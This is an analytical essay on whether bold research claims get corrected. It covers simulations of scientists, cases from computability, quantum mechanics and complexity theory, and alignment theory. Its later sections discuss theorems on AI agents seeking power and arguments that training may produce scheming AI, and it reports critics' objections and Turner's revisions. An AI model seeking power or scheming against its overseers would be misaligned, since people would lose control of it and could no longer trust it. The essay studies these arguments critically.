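Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compares the two kinds of sharing directly. Ten simulated scientists investigated a true hypothesis for 100 rounds, running one test each per round. The tests were right between 51 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the simulation. Assaad then compared groups whose members:

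- kept their results to themselves;
- shared their data;
- averaged their credences with their neighbours'; or
- told their neighbours only "yes" or "no", depending on whether their credence was above or below 0.5.

When the scientists interpreted evidence correctly, groups that shared data did best, followed by groups that averaged. When some scientists overrated the evidence and others underrated it, averaging did best because their errors tended to cancel out. The yes-or-no groups generally did worse than groups that didn't communicate at all, and they often became certain of the wrong answer.

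A short calculation shows why. Suppose tests are right 60 per cent of the time, and listeners give each report as much weight as a test. A positive test then multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a "no" from a neighbour divides them by 1.5. A scientist who starts at even odds, gets a positive result and hears "no" from eight neighbours ends up with odds of

1.5 × (1/1.5)⁸ ≈ 0.06,

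or a credence of about 5.5 per cent. She will now say "no" herself, despite her own evidence, and her neighbours will count that as a further test.

The speakers in this model are sincere, so none of them deliberately overclaims. But a scientist with a credence of 0.51 sends the same message as one with a credence of 0.99, so listeners can't tell how confident she is, just as they can't from a flat assertion. Groups that exchanged their actual credences did much better, which gives some support for labelling conjectures with a probability. The support is limited because real readers would notice when a colleague was repeating herself rather than reporting a new experiment. Assaad takes the result to show that yes-or-no testimony is too crude a picture of how scientists communicate.

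A model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which biased agents try to sway everyone else, may come closest to modeling pure advocacy. Rosenstock and colleagues report that well-connected communities resist such agents better than sparse ones, which is the opposite of Zollman's result. Wu and O'Connor add that agents who never give up their bias may prevent a group from ever agreeing. An overclaimer who intends to back down when someone finds a counterexample should do less damage, but backing down may not undo all of it. In a model Zollman describes, only people who have already picked up a false claim will pass on the correction, so the correction spreads less far than the claim did.

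### Fields with few experiments

All these simulated scientists have plenty of data. Seven of Zollman's scientists run 70 million trials between them over 10,000 rounds. If B's true success rate is 51 per cent, it takes roughly 15,000 trials to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is above 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A field that ran ten informative tests a year would need 1,500 years. At that pace, the scientist with the Beta(30, 20) prior would take about five years to abandon a method that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time.

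Premature abandonment is most likely when samples are small, which is a reason for a field like alignment to be more stubborn. But the simulated groups have no deadline for reaching agreement, while alignment researchers may have to advise on powerful systems long before the evidence settles their disagreements. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that a group that has to choose a decent option and act on it may do better with less intransigence, even though it is then less likely to find the best one.

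The evidence in conceptual work is also different. A failed trial of B is weak evidence against it, because even a good method often fails, which is why ignoring early disappointments can help. But one genuine counterexample refutes a sufficiency claim. Its defenders can reasonably hold out while they check whether the counterexample is genuine, but they can't put a genuine one down to bad luck. A definition doesn't have a success rate at all. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) comes a little closer to conceptual work because its simulated scientists build theories instead of choosing between two options, but they still judge those theories by experiment.

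When tests are possible but scarce, persistence is most useful for ideas that would be much better than their rivals if right. A method that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding four or fewer times in ten trials, which would make it look worse than a method that succeeds half the time. After 50 trials, the chance that it has succeeded less than half the time falls to about 0.1 per cent. For a method that succeeds 51 per cent of the time, the 40 extra trials barely help, because the chance of a misleading result is still about 39 per cent. A funder could pay for 50 trials of an unpopular method and announce in advance that it will then reconsider, and the researchers could say throughout that they expect the method to fail.

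## Do strong claims get corrected? The record in mathematics, computing and physics

Simulated scientists correct their mistakes by running more trials, which theorists usually can't do. Theorists in mathematics, computing and physics have still made many strong claims, and the cases below show how some of them fared. For each claim, we consider whether people labelled it as a conjecture, how easily someone could produce a counterexample, and how long any error lasted. Labels did little to speed up correction in these cases, but they made it much easier to work out what else was in doubt once a claim failed.

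### A definition that held

An effective method is a procedure that a person can carry out by following instructions, without insight or ingenuity. In the 1930s mathematicians wanted to prove that no effective method could settle certain questions, such as whether a given formula of logic is provable, but they first needed a precise definition of the concept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently published formal replacements for it in 1936.

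Church proposed defining the functions people can calculate by an effective method as exactly those definable in the lambda calculus, a notation he had invented. At first his main evidence was that every calculable function anyone had tried turned out to be definable in it. In 1934 he put the idea to the logician Kurt Gödel, who found it thoroughly unsatisfactory and suggested writing down axioms for the informal concept of calculability and working from those.

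A counterexample would have been a function that people could plainly calculate but that the definition left out. For weaker definitions, such functions are easy to find. Suppose someone claims that the calculable functions are those on a list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and that a person can work out any value of any function on the list. Now define

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

Anyone can calculate g, but it differs from the first function at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. This argument shows that the primitive recursive functions, a large class that includes addition, multiplication and powers, don't include every calculable function. Church's student Stephen Kleene recalled that he tried to refute Church's proposal in the same way, and became a supporter overnight when he saw why he couldn't. The argument fails there because some calculations in Church's notation never finish,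 and no effective method identifies them all. There is therefore no general way to work out fₙ(n), so g isn't calculable in this case.

Turing supplied the argument that Gödel wanted. He analysed what a person does when calculating with a pencil on squared paper. The person can distinguish a limited number of symbols, see a few squares at a time and be in a limited number of states of mind, so a simple machine can imitate every step. Turing's definition looked very different from Church's, but it picked out the same functions. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Alonzo Church*, Gödel later said that Turing had established the correct definition "beyond any doubt". Church, in his *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, agreed that Turing's version had the advantage of matching the ordinary concept in an immediately evident way.

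Emil Post, who published almost the same model as Turing in 1936, was more cautious. He called the match between the formal definition and the ordinary concept of computability a "working hypothesis", and warned that calling it a definition would hide the need to keep verifying it. Church objected in a review of Post's paper. He argued that a hypothesis about the ordinary concept had no exact meaning because the concept had no exact definition, and that once people adopted the formal definition there would be nothing left to verify.

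Post seems to have been right. The function g refutes a bad definition even though nobody has defined "effective" exactly, because everyone agrees that a person could calculate g. If Church had chosen the primitive recursive functions, his reply to Post would have protected that mistake too. Post's label also did the idea no harm, and ninety years later nobody has produced an accepted counterexample. The case gives little support to overclaiming, because Turing's argument persuaded Gödel after Church's confident wording had failed to.

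### A proof that physicists trusted for too long

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Some physicists hoped that hidden variables, facts about a particle that the theory leaves out, determined each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that many readers took to rule out hidden variables.

The argument relied on a rule about averages. Suppose physicists prepare many particles in the same way, then measure a quantity A on some, B on others, and the sum A + B on the rest. Quantum mechanics implies that

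average of (A + B) = average of A + average of B.

Von Neumann assumed that the rule for adding averages holds for every group of particles, including a group in which all the particles have the same hidden variables. In such a group, every measurement of A gives the same result, so the average of A is that result. The individual results would therefore have to add up too.

No hidden variables could satisfy von Neumann's rule, as an electron's spin shows. Measured along any direction, the spin is +1 or −1 in suitable units. Let A and B be the spins along two directions at right angles. Physicists can measure A + B by measuring the spin halfway between the two directions and multiplying by √2. According to quantum mechanics, the result is always about +1.41 or −1.41. Under von Neumann's rule, the hidden variables would have to give A + B a value equal to the sum of their values for A and B.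 Each of those values is +1 or −1, so the sum can only be 2, 0 or −2.

It is a mistake to expect the individual results for A, B and A + B to add up, because each measurement takes a different setting of the apparatus and nobody can use all three on the same electron at once. Only the averages have to add up. If physicists prepare electrons so that A + B always gives +1.41, then A and B separately give +1 about 85 per cent of the time and −1 the rest of the time. Each therefore averages about 0.707, and the two averages add up to about 1.41. A theory with hidden variables can reproduce all of these results.

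The philosopher Grete Hermann found the gap in 1935. As *Hidden Variables* (2024) recounts, she objected that von Neumann had justified his rule only for groups of particles in the same quantum state, and not for groups that also shared some undiscovered property. Her work remained largely unknown, and physicists generally took the proof as strong support for the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics. In 1952 David Bohm revived a hidden-variable theory that Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. It makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, so it is a counterexample to any claim that such theories are impossible. John Bell published the same criticism as Hermann in 1966, without knowing of hers.

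Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, called the assumption in von Neumann's proof silly and wondered whether the people who appealed to the proof had ever studied it. Others think Bell and Hermann misread it. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that it establishes something important. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit quantum mechanics' framework for describing physical quantities. Mermin and Rüdiger Schack defend Bell and Hermann in *Homer nodded* (2018). They think von Neumann failed to point out that a theory could break his rule for individual cases without undermining the rest of quantum mechanics.

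If Bub and Dieks are right, von Neumann claimed only what he had proved, and his readers dropped the condition. Either way, physicists spent decades repeating a conclusion that the assumptions didn't support. The damage this did is harder to judge. Hidden variables offered no new predictions, so most physicists might have ignored them anyway.

The error persisted for 34 years, 31 of them after Hermann had explained it, although checking it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. An easy counterexample clearly doesn't correct a claim if nobody looks for it, or if nobody reads the person who found it. Euler's formula also went uncorrected for about sixty years, although anyone could have built a counterexample out of wood. But von Neumann had stated his assumptions, which let Bell identify the faulty one. Bell then proved his own theorem about hidden variables without that assumption, much as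 Lakatos's Teacher turned a broken proof into a better one.

### A hypothesis with its label in its name

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every setting means checking up to 2ⁿ of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, known as SETH, allows longer conditions and implies that the best possible algorithm gets arbitrarily close to needing 2ⁿ steps as the conditions get longer.

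These are much bolder than the familiar conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says only that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of n. Their boldness made them useful. For example, the edit distance between two strings of letters is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and the standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that nobody can do much better unless SETH is false. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

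1. Take a satisfiability puzzle with N variables and split them into two halves. Each half has about 2^(N/2) possible settings.
2. Encode the settings of each half as a string whose length is also about 2^(N/2), so that the edit distance between the two strings reveals whether the puzzle has a solution.
3. Suppose someone finds an algorithm for edit distance that takes n^1.9 steps. It would solve the puzzle in about (2^(N/2))^1.9 = 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH rules out when the puzzle's conditions are long enough.

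About two years before the refutation, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing hypotheses like these. He published them after the refutation in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he thought worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". He had a further reason to believe P ≠ NP, that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and he wished the other hypotheses had something similar.

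In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm found by AI. The abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the result to an internal Claude model and reports that a computer-checkable version exists. For conditions of any fixed length, the new algorithms run in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c. SETH implies the original hypothesis, so it fell too.

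Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting of the variables unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store such a puzzle, so nobody could have refuted ETH by timing programs. A refutation needed a new algorithm and a proof that it was fast.

The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, almost as long as von Neumann's proof, even though everyone called it a hypothesis. It lasted partly because the refutation was hard to find. But other people posted simpler versions within days, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described an even simpler one, so some of the delay may have come from too few people looking. Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation* (2015) described Ryan Williams as one of the only experts trying to refute SETH.

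Williams's work is good evidence that strong claims help. His attempts to refute SETH had not succeeded by then, but they led to a faster algorithm for finding shortest paths, another for finding nearest neighbours, and what Lance Fortnow called the best progress in nearly 25 years on an important question about circuits. Williams told Quanta Magazine that he made a lot of progress as long as he believed SETH was false. A precise claim gave him something definite to attack, and its defenders didn't have to exaggerate their confidence in it.

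### What lost its support

A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" remains valid after the hypothesis is refuted, but it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard. The refutation doesn't show that the problem is easy either, as Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The argument above turns a fast algorithm for edit distance into a fast algorithm for satisfiability, not the reverse, so edit distance may still take about n² steps.

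Researchers could sort out the consequences quickly because each theorem named its assumption and its proof stayed valid whether or not that assumption was true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fallen hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability puzzles of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99.

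The new algorithms save far less than that. If n is 2^10000, they multiply the exponent by about 13.3/100, or 0.13, ignoring constants. Replacing n with n^0.99 would divide the exponent by 2^100.

To see what this rescues, suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT puzzle of size s into another problem of size s^b. Brunner and colleagues show that the second problem, at size L, can't then have an algorithm that takes only

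2^(L^(1/b − ε))

steps, for any fixed ε above zero. One example is finding a route that visits every point of a flat network once and returns to the start, for which b is 2. The old hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √L. The replacement still rules out L^0.49, but not √L divided by log L. Many bounds survive in this slightly weaker form, while those that depended on a logarithmic factor do not.

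*Running-Time Lower Bounds* (Molter, 2026) recovers some of the lost bounds from a standard assumption about finding groups of mutually connected points in networks, but these bounds apply only to algorithms for which someone can compute when a given saving begins. The edit-distance bound in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) requires a newer assumption about puzzles whose conditions get longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's guarantee covers only conditions of fixed length.

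| Claim | What it rested on | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting every point of a flat network takes about 2^(√n) steps | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Survives, slightly weakened, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| Picking one point from each row of a k-by-k grid, all mutually connected, takes an exponent of about k log k | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The Satisfiability Hypothesis gives only an exponent close to k |
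| Edit distance takes about n² steps | SETH | Follows from the new assumption Zhou uses |
| Known methods for approximating the shortest network joining a set of points are nearly the best possible | A stronger relative of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Partly open again |

The last row comes from *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which adds that computer scientists disagree about whether the replacement hypothesis is reasonable. Caution is justified because its support is much like its predecessor's, in that nobody has found a fast enough algorithm. The retreat also resembles Dumas's defence of Prout, in which each failure led to a smaller unit that was harder to refute. Gasarch suggested a weaker version of another fallen hypothesis, which would hold "at least until AI gives" an algorithm that beats it. Unlike Dumas's smaller unit, though, these weaker hypotheses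 come with a clear account of which results depend on them. Brunner and colleagues also discuss what to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails.

Several similar hypotheses were refuted in the same few weeks. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted one with a result that he credits almost entirely to AI, and listed more than a dozen kinds of problem whose bounds had "lost their basis". He wrote that researchers use hypotheses to mark the frontier of what they know and to decide where to concentrate their efforts, rather than treating them as dogmas. His refutation also gave faster algorithms for several of the problems. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the refutations as a reason to prove bounds that need no hypothesis, though this is currently possible only for restricted kinds of algorithm.

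None of this looks like entrenchment. Computer scientists reorganised their results within about a month, whereas physicists kept citing von Neumann for three decades after Hermann's paper. The labels probably explain some of the difference, but the cases also differ in other ways. The 2026 refutations came from famous companies and had computer-checked proofs, while Hermann was a little-known philosopher writing in an obscure journal.

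The labels worked less well on outsiders. Backurs and Indyk put "unless SETH is false" in their title, but a *Boston Globe* headline said that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking "for a Solution That Doesn't Exist". Williams worried that a funding agency that believed the headline would never fund work on edit distance again.

Moshe Vardi, the editor of Communications of the ACM, worried in 2016 that researchers who get used to making assumptions find it easier to make stronger ones. He thought even the title implied that nobody should expect SETH to be false. He wrote that if he had to bet, he would bet on better algorithms over better proofs of hardness. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove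 them soon. Excitable headlines didn't bother him, because they get the public interested. Fortnow's prediction held for ten years before Vardi's proved right, but neither gave a probability, so it is hard to say whose confidence was better judged.

### When the assumption turns out to be true

Mathematicians had treated the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in much the same way, proving many theorems that assumed it or a generalised version. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof, found with Claude, of the original hypothesis and its extension to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

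The careful labelling helped here too, because mathematicians could see which theorems had become unconditional. One was behind a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. The test checks a number n against a series of smaller numbers, and if the generalised hypothesis holds, checking those up to 2(ln n)² is enough to expose any n that isn't prime. For a number of about 100 digits, that means roughly 106,000 checks, and the guarantee no longer depends on a conjecture. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of a conjecture by Emil Artin, however, assumes the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, so the new result doesn't make it unconditional. If Miller and Hooley had stated their conclusions without the assumptions, nobody could have told the two cases apart without redoing the work.

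The two hypotheses also differed in how easily someone could have found a counterexample. A single nontrivial zero of the zeta function off the critical line would have refuted the Riemann hypothesis, and computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding one. Nobody could run a comparable search against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Surviving decades of scrutiny was therefore much stronger evidence for the Riemann hypothesis.

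### Can a theory of agents do without experiments?

Researchers in agent foundations sometimes cite computability theory as a model for their own work. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair writes that it is hard to think how an experiment would be relevant to the field. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and in Altair's view current AI models don't display what the theory is meant to explain. Researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to understand what follows from them. Altair doubts that Turing needed experiments to solve any problem he ran into in 1936. Archimedes could not have discovered computability theory, because nothing in his experience would have pointed him to the right concepts, but Altair thinks today's researchers have seen enough of agents to find the concepts they need.

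The cases above support part of this. People tested Church's definition, found the gap in von Neumann's proof and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis using arguments, small worked examples and an algorithm, without needing experiments.

But Turing had an advantage that agent foundations lacks. People largely agreed about which procedures were effective, so they would have recognised a counterexample. Today there is no such agreement about whether a thermostat, a bacterium or a language model is an agent, so if a formula gives an answer that seems wrong for one of these, its author can dispute the example. Altair concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

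Computability theory also passed several fairly independent checks. Suppose that one proposed definition in 100 is right, that a right one always passes a certain kind of check, and that a wrong one passes it 20 per cent of the time. After one success, the definition has only about a 5 per cent chance of being right. After three independent successes the chance is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.56.

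Kleene's failed attempt at refutation, Turing's analysis and the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions were all checks on Church's definition of computability, though not completely independent ones. Proving ten theorems from one definition of "agent" does not amount to ten checks on that definition.

Von Neumann's proof may be the more instructive precedent. His mathematics was sound, but the problem was what his assumption implied about real measurements. Similarly, a theorem about agents can be mathematically sound and still fail to describe any actual AI system because of what it assumes.

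A commenter on Altair's post argued that computability theory is a misleading example, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget that most elegant mathematics never does. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise, and the comparison assumes that agency will be too. The commenter thought theorists need experiments to find out whether their mathematics describes anything real.

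Another reader replied that thinking from first principles has produced many of science's most basic concepts, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. People forget most experiments too, so a high failure rate doesn't distinguish the two approaches. The reader added that a success rate doesn't measure how much each success is worth. This is similar to Jeffrey's point that even a small chance of valuable knowledge can justify an inquiry.

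That is a fair answer to the complaint about memory, but it assumes that somebody can recognise the successful idea. The commenter replied that the system is working when a bad theory is discarded because of an experiment, while a theorist with no use for experiments cannot find out that a theory doesn't fit. This goes too far, since Hermann and Bell found a misfit without any experiment. However, they could compare von Neumann's assumption with a well-tested theory of measurement, and agent foundations has nothing similar to compare its assumptions with. The cases in this section include only errors that somebody eventually found, so they probably make correction look more reliable than it is.

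The commenter also quoted an older exchange about bold simplifications. One person imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets must move in circles and the other saying that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong, but its successors discover how planets move, because the second group "has no energy to move forward". Richard Ngo replied that planets happen to be easy to formalise. On questions such as what makes people happy or what makes a startup succeed, he said, the first group might spend years writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications, while the second made progress by trying things out.

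Whether agency is more like planetary motion or more like happiness is partly an empirical question. The commenter observed that people resemble the theorists' agents in some ways and not in others, and that existing AI models are easy to test. Altair answers that these models don't yet show the relevant behaviour. That could be true, but then a theorist should say in advance what a system must be able to do for the theory to apply.

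## Do strong claims get corrected? The record in alignment theory

Alignment theorists seldom say in advance what would count against their ideas, but their readers often do afterwards. Three claims have been public long enough to follow from their first statement to late 2026: that some formal definitions hold up under any amount of pressure, that most goals give an agent reason to seek power, and that different minds settle on much the same concepts. There is no clear sign that anyone said more than they believed, though in one case the author left out a complication and hoped a reader would raise it.

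### True Names and the leaking radio

Goodhart's law says that when people reward a proxy for what they want, the proxy tends to stop tracking it. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. In the story, the factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. Wentworth thinks that a good enough mathematical definition, which he calls a True Name, can keep tracking what people want, though many people conclude that every proxy eventually fails.

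Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that leaks radio signals. Its engineers first make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but a clever adversary extracts information using more complicated statistics. Wentworth claimed without qualification that if the engineers instead make sure the leak has zero mutual information with the internal signals, "it doesn't matter how much optimization pressure an adversary applies".

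The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about X disappear, on average, when someone learns Y, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Correlation is a weaker test. Suppose an internal signal X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the device leaks X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel, but the leak still rules out half the possibilities, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

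A commenter called Wentworth's claim "flat out wrong". Suppose K is one bit of a private key, E is a bit that an adversary can read from the device's electricity use, and R is the radio leak. K and E are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. R is 1 if K and E differ and 0 if they match, an operation called XOR:

| K (key) | E (electricity) | R = K XOR E (radio) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
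| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. If the adversary sees only that R is 1, the key could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the same goes for E. But an adversary who sees both can read off the key. In symbols,

I(K; R) = 0, I(K; E) = 0, but I(K; (R, E)) = 1.

Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, pointed to the same fact about one-time pads, which encrypt a message by combining it with a random key in this way.

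The repair is to count everything the adversary observes together. If O stands for all of it, the engineers need I(K; O) = 0. Processing data can't add information about its source, so for any method f that the adversary tries,

I(K; f(O)) ≤ I(K; O) = 0.

This is as strong as Wentworth wanted. He may have meant something close to it, since he wrote of zero mutual information with "whatever signals are passed around inside the system". His requirement rules out the leak if E is one of those signals and we take the signals jointly, because R has 1 bit of mutual information with the pair (K, E). But if E comes from outside the device, his requirement permits the leak whether we take the signals jointly or separately.

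The repaired claim depends on the engineers knowing what belongs in O. Another reader distinguished two ways a secure design can fail. The engineers might overlook an output, such as vibrations, or they might know about an output but miss a clever way of exploiting it. A proof about mutual information rules out the second failure but only helps the engineers look for the first.

### An approximation left for the comments

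Another reader objected that exactly zero mutual information is unattainable and that nobody could confirm it if it were attained. For example, if two fair coins are flipped three times each and both land heads, heads, tails, the sample has about 0.92 bits of mutual information even though the coins are independent.

Wentworth thanked the reader for raising a technical point that "didn't make sense to include in the post" but that he had hoped someone would bring up. He answered that Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail in new situations, and not about small errors. Suppose a proxy v is always within ε of the true value u. Then whatever option v ranks highest satisfies

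u(chosen) ≥ v(chosen) − ε ≥ v(best) − ε ≥ u(best) − 2ε.

If a proxy and the true objective both use a 100-point scale and never differ by more than 1 point, the option the proxy scores highest is at most 2 points worse on the true objective than the best option.

The reply is correct, but it requires the proxy to be close everywhere, including in situations nobody has tried. Small leaks can also add up. If each transmission reveals at most 0.001 bits about a fixed 128-bit key, that limit still allows 128,000 transmissions to reveal the whole key. The engineers therefore need a bound on the total information the device will leak over its lifetime.

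The objector added that measurements of a physical device can't establish such a bound. Wentworth compared the problem with software, where no general method can decide whether a program will stop, yet programmers routinely write programs that do. The objector replied that programmers can read their own code, whereas a physical device is partly a black box. This seems right about unknown leaks, although engineers know a good deal about devices they have designed.

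Wentworth did change one sentence, which defined a True Name as a formulation "sufficiently precise" to withstand optimisation. He replaced "precise" with "robust" after a commenter pointed out that precision wasn't the important feature. The sentence about mutual information is unchanged, so newcomers who skip the comments read the flawed version. One reader reported meeting several people who, after reading the post, seemed confused about how engineers could use the concept.

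It is unclear whether this was a deliberate overclaim. Wentworth knowingly left out a complication and wanted readers to find it, which is close to the practice this report is about. But he thought the claim survived the complication, so his wording may well have matched his credence. Nothing shows whether he had thought of the XOR case. When he wrote that the post "mostly fails", he meant that it didn't convey the intuitions behind the research.

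*Why Agent Foundations?* also proposes an "acid test" for a True Name, which requires proving, "both empirically and mathematically", that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In the comments, Wentworth gave the example of force, whose modern definition people trust largely because force, measured independently, reliably equals mass times acceleration. Mutual information does well on this test. Another commenter observed that researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards, talk about "agents", "actions" and "rewards" without a True Name for any of them.

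### The power-seeking theorems

Those same terms appear in the best-known theorems about whether AI would seek power. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that survival, resources and similar things help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Alignment researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to make it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states, actions and rewards. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible.

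Their main idea is a counting argument. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore stay on in the other 18. If the room had 99 states, the robot should stay on in 99 per cent of the assignments.

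The theorems generalise this. Roughly, if the outcomes of one action include a relabelled copy of the outcomes of another, then at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward at s, V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting there, γ is how heavily it weighs later rewards, and E averages over possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can go straight to any of n states and stay there has power n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for the room with three states.

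Turner and colleagues stated that these results covered only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, and pointed out that designers usually try to choose good rewards rather than arbitrary ones. They also suggested that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but labelled this a conjecture. In a later version, they warned that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

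But they also called optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. That is a claim about how to define such agents, and no theorem about optimal policies could show whether it was right.

### How people read them

Readers took the theorems as support for the thesis about real AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites them as a formal statement of instrumental convergence, though it specifies that they concern optimal policies and random rewards. One critic warned on a forum that nobody should cite Turner's paper as a proof of a core alignment argument, and thought its title could give that impression. Turner replied that this advice had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He said he had since put more care into hedging than most authors he could recall, and that "at some point, you're hedging too much."

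The same critic offered a counterexample to the simple summary that optimal policies seek power. A car drives down a one-way street with five stopping places, the last of which counts as being shut down. At the first place, staying is optimal only if that place has the highest of the five rewards, so 80 per cent of reward assignments favour driving on. Yet driving on reduces the car's power from 5/6 to 4/5, because it can never go back. Turner replied that most optimal policies still stop before the last place, and that the theorem linking power to optimality didn't apply because the places reachable by staying overlap with those reachable by leaving. He agreed that the paper needed to explain this condition better.

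The critic also argued that the exact symmetries the theorems need disappear in a world with much randomness. In a version of Pac-Man where one ghost moves at random, no policy can guarantee a particular final arrangement, so the relabelling no longer works. The paper had mentioned irregular randomness as a difficulty. These objections narrowed the theorems' scope but did not show that any theorem was false.

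### Turner's change of mind

Richard Ngo had made a more basic objection, that it was misguided to study optimal policies at all, in an exchange that seems to date from an early version of the theory. He argued that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have babies born knowing an enormous amount, but we learn nothing from that about how people behave. He also pointed out that he could be sure AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, wouldn't take over the world, although he knew almost nothing about optimal play.

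Turner compared his approach to that of a physicist who starts by treating a cow as a sphere and adds realistic details later. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different thing. In his view, an optimal policy is more like a perfect cheat sheet than like skill, and the two look alike only in very simple cases. He added that an AI may learn goals that differ greatly from the rewards used to train it.

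Turner disagreed at the time. He later wrote in a note added to the exchange that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his own work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems might show something interesting about an agent's internal goals, but no longer about optimal policies for a reward function.

In his public list of his own mistakes, Turner dates part of this change to July 2022, over two and a half years after the first version of the paper. He had realised that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to get reward. In many training methods, the reward mostly determines how strongly each experience changes the network. By then, he and Prasad Tadepalli had extended the theory. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* no longer required policies to be optimal or agents to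 observe everything. Turner thought this paper might apply to realistic systems, but he was reluctant to publicise it because he expected it to reinforce misguided worries about utility maximisation.

In March 2024 he went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving the theorems and describing both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. His main target was a similar argument, that training will probably produce scheming AI because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. He borrowed a reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argued that far more functions fit a set of addition problems but fail on new ones than add correctly. By the same reasoning, neural networks should almost never generalise, but they often do. Counting possibilities is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce.

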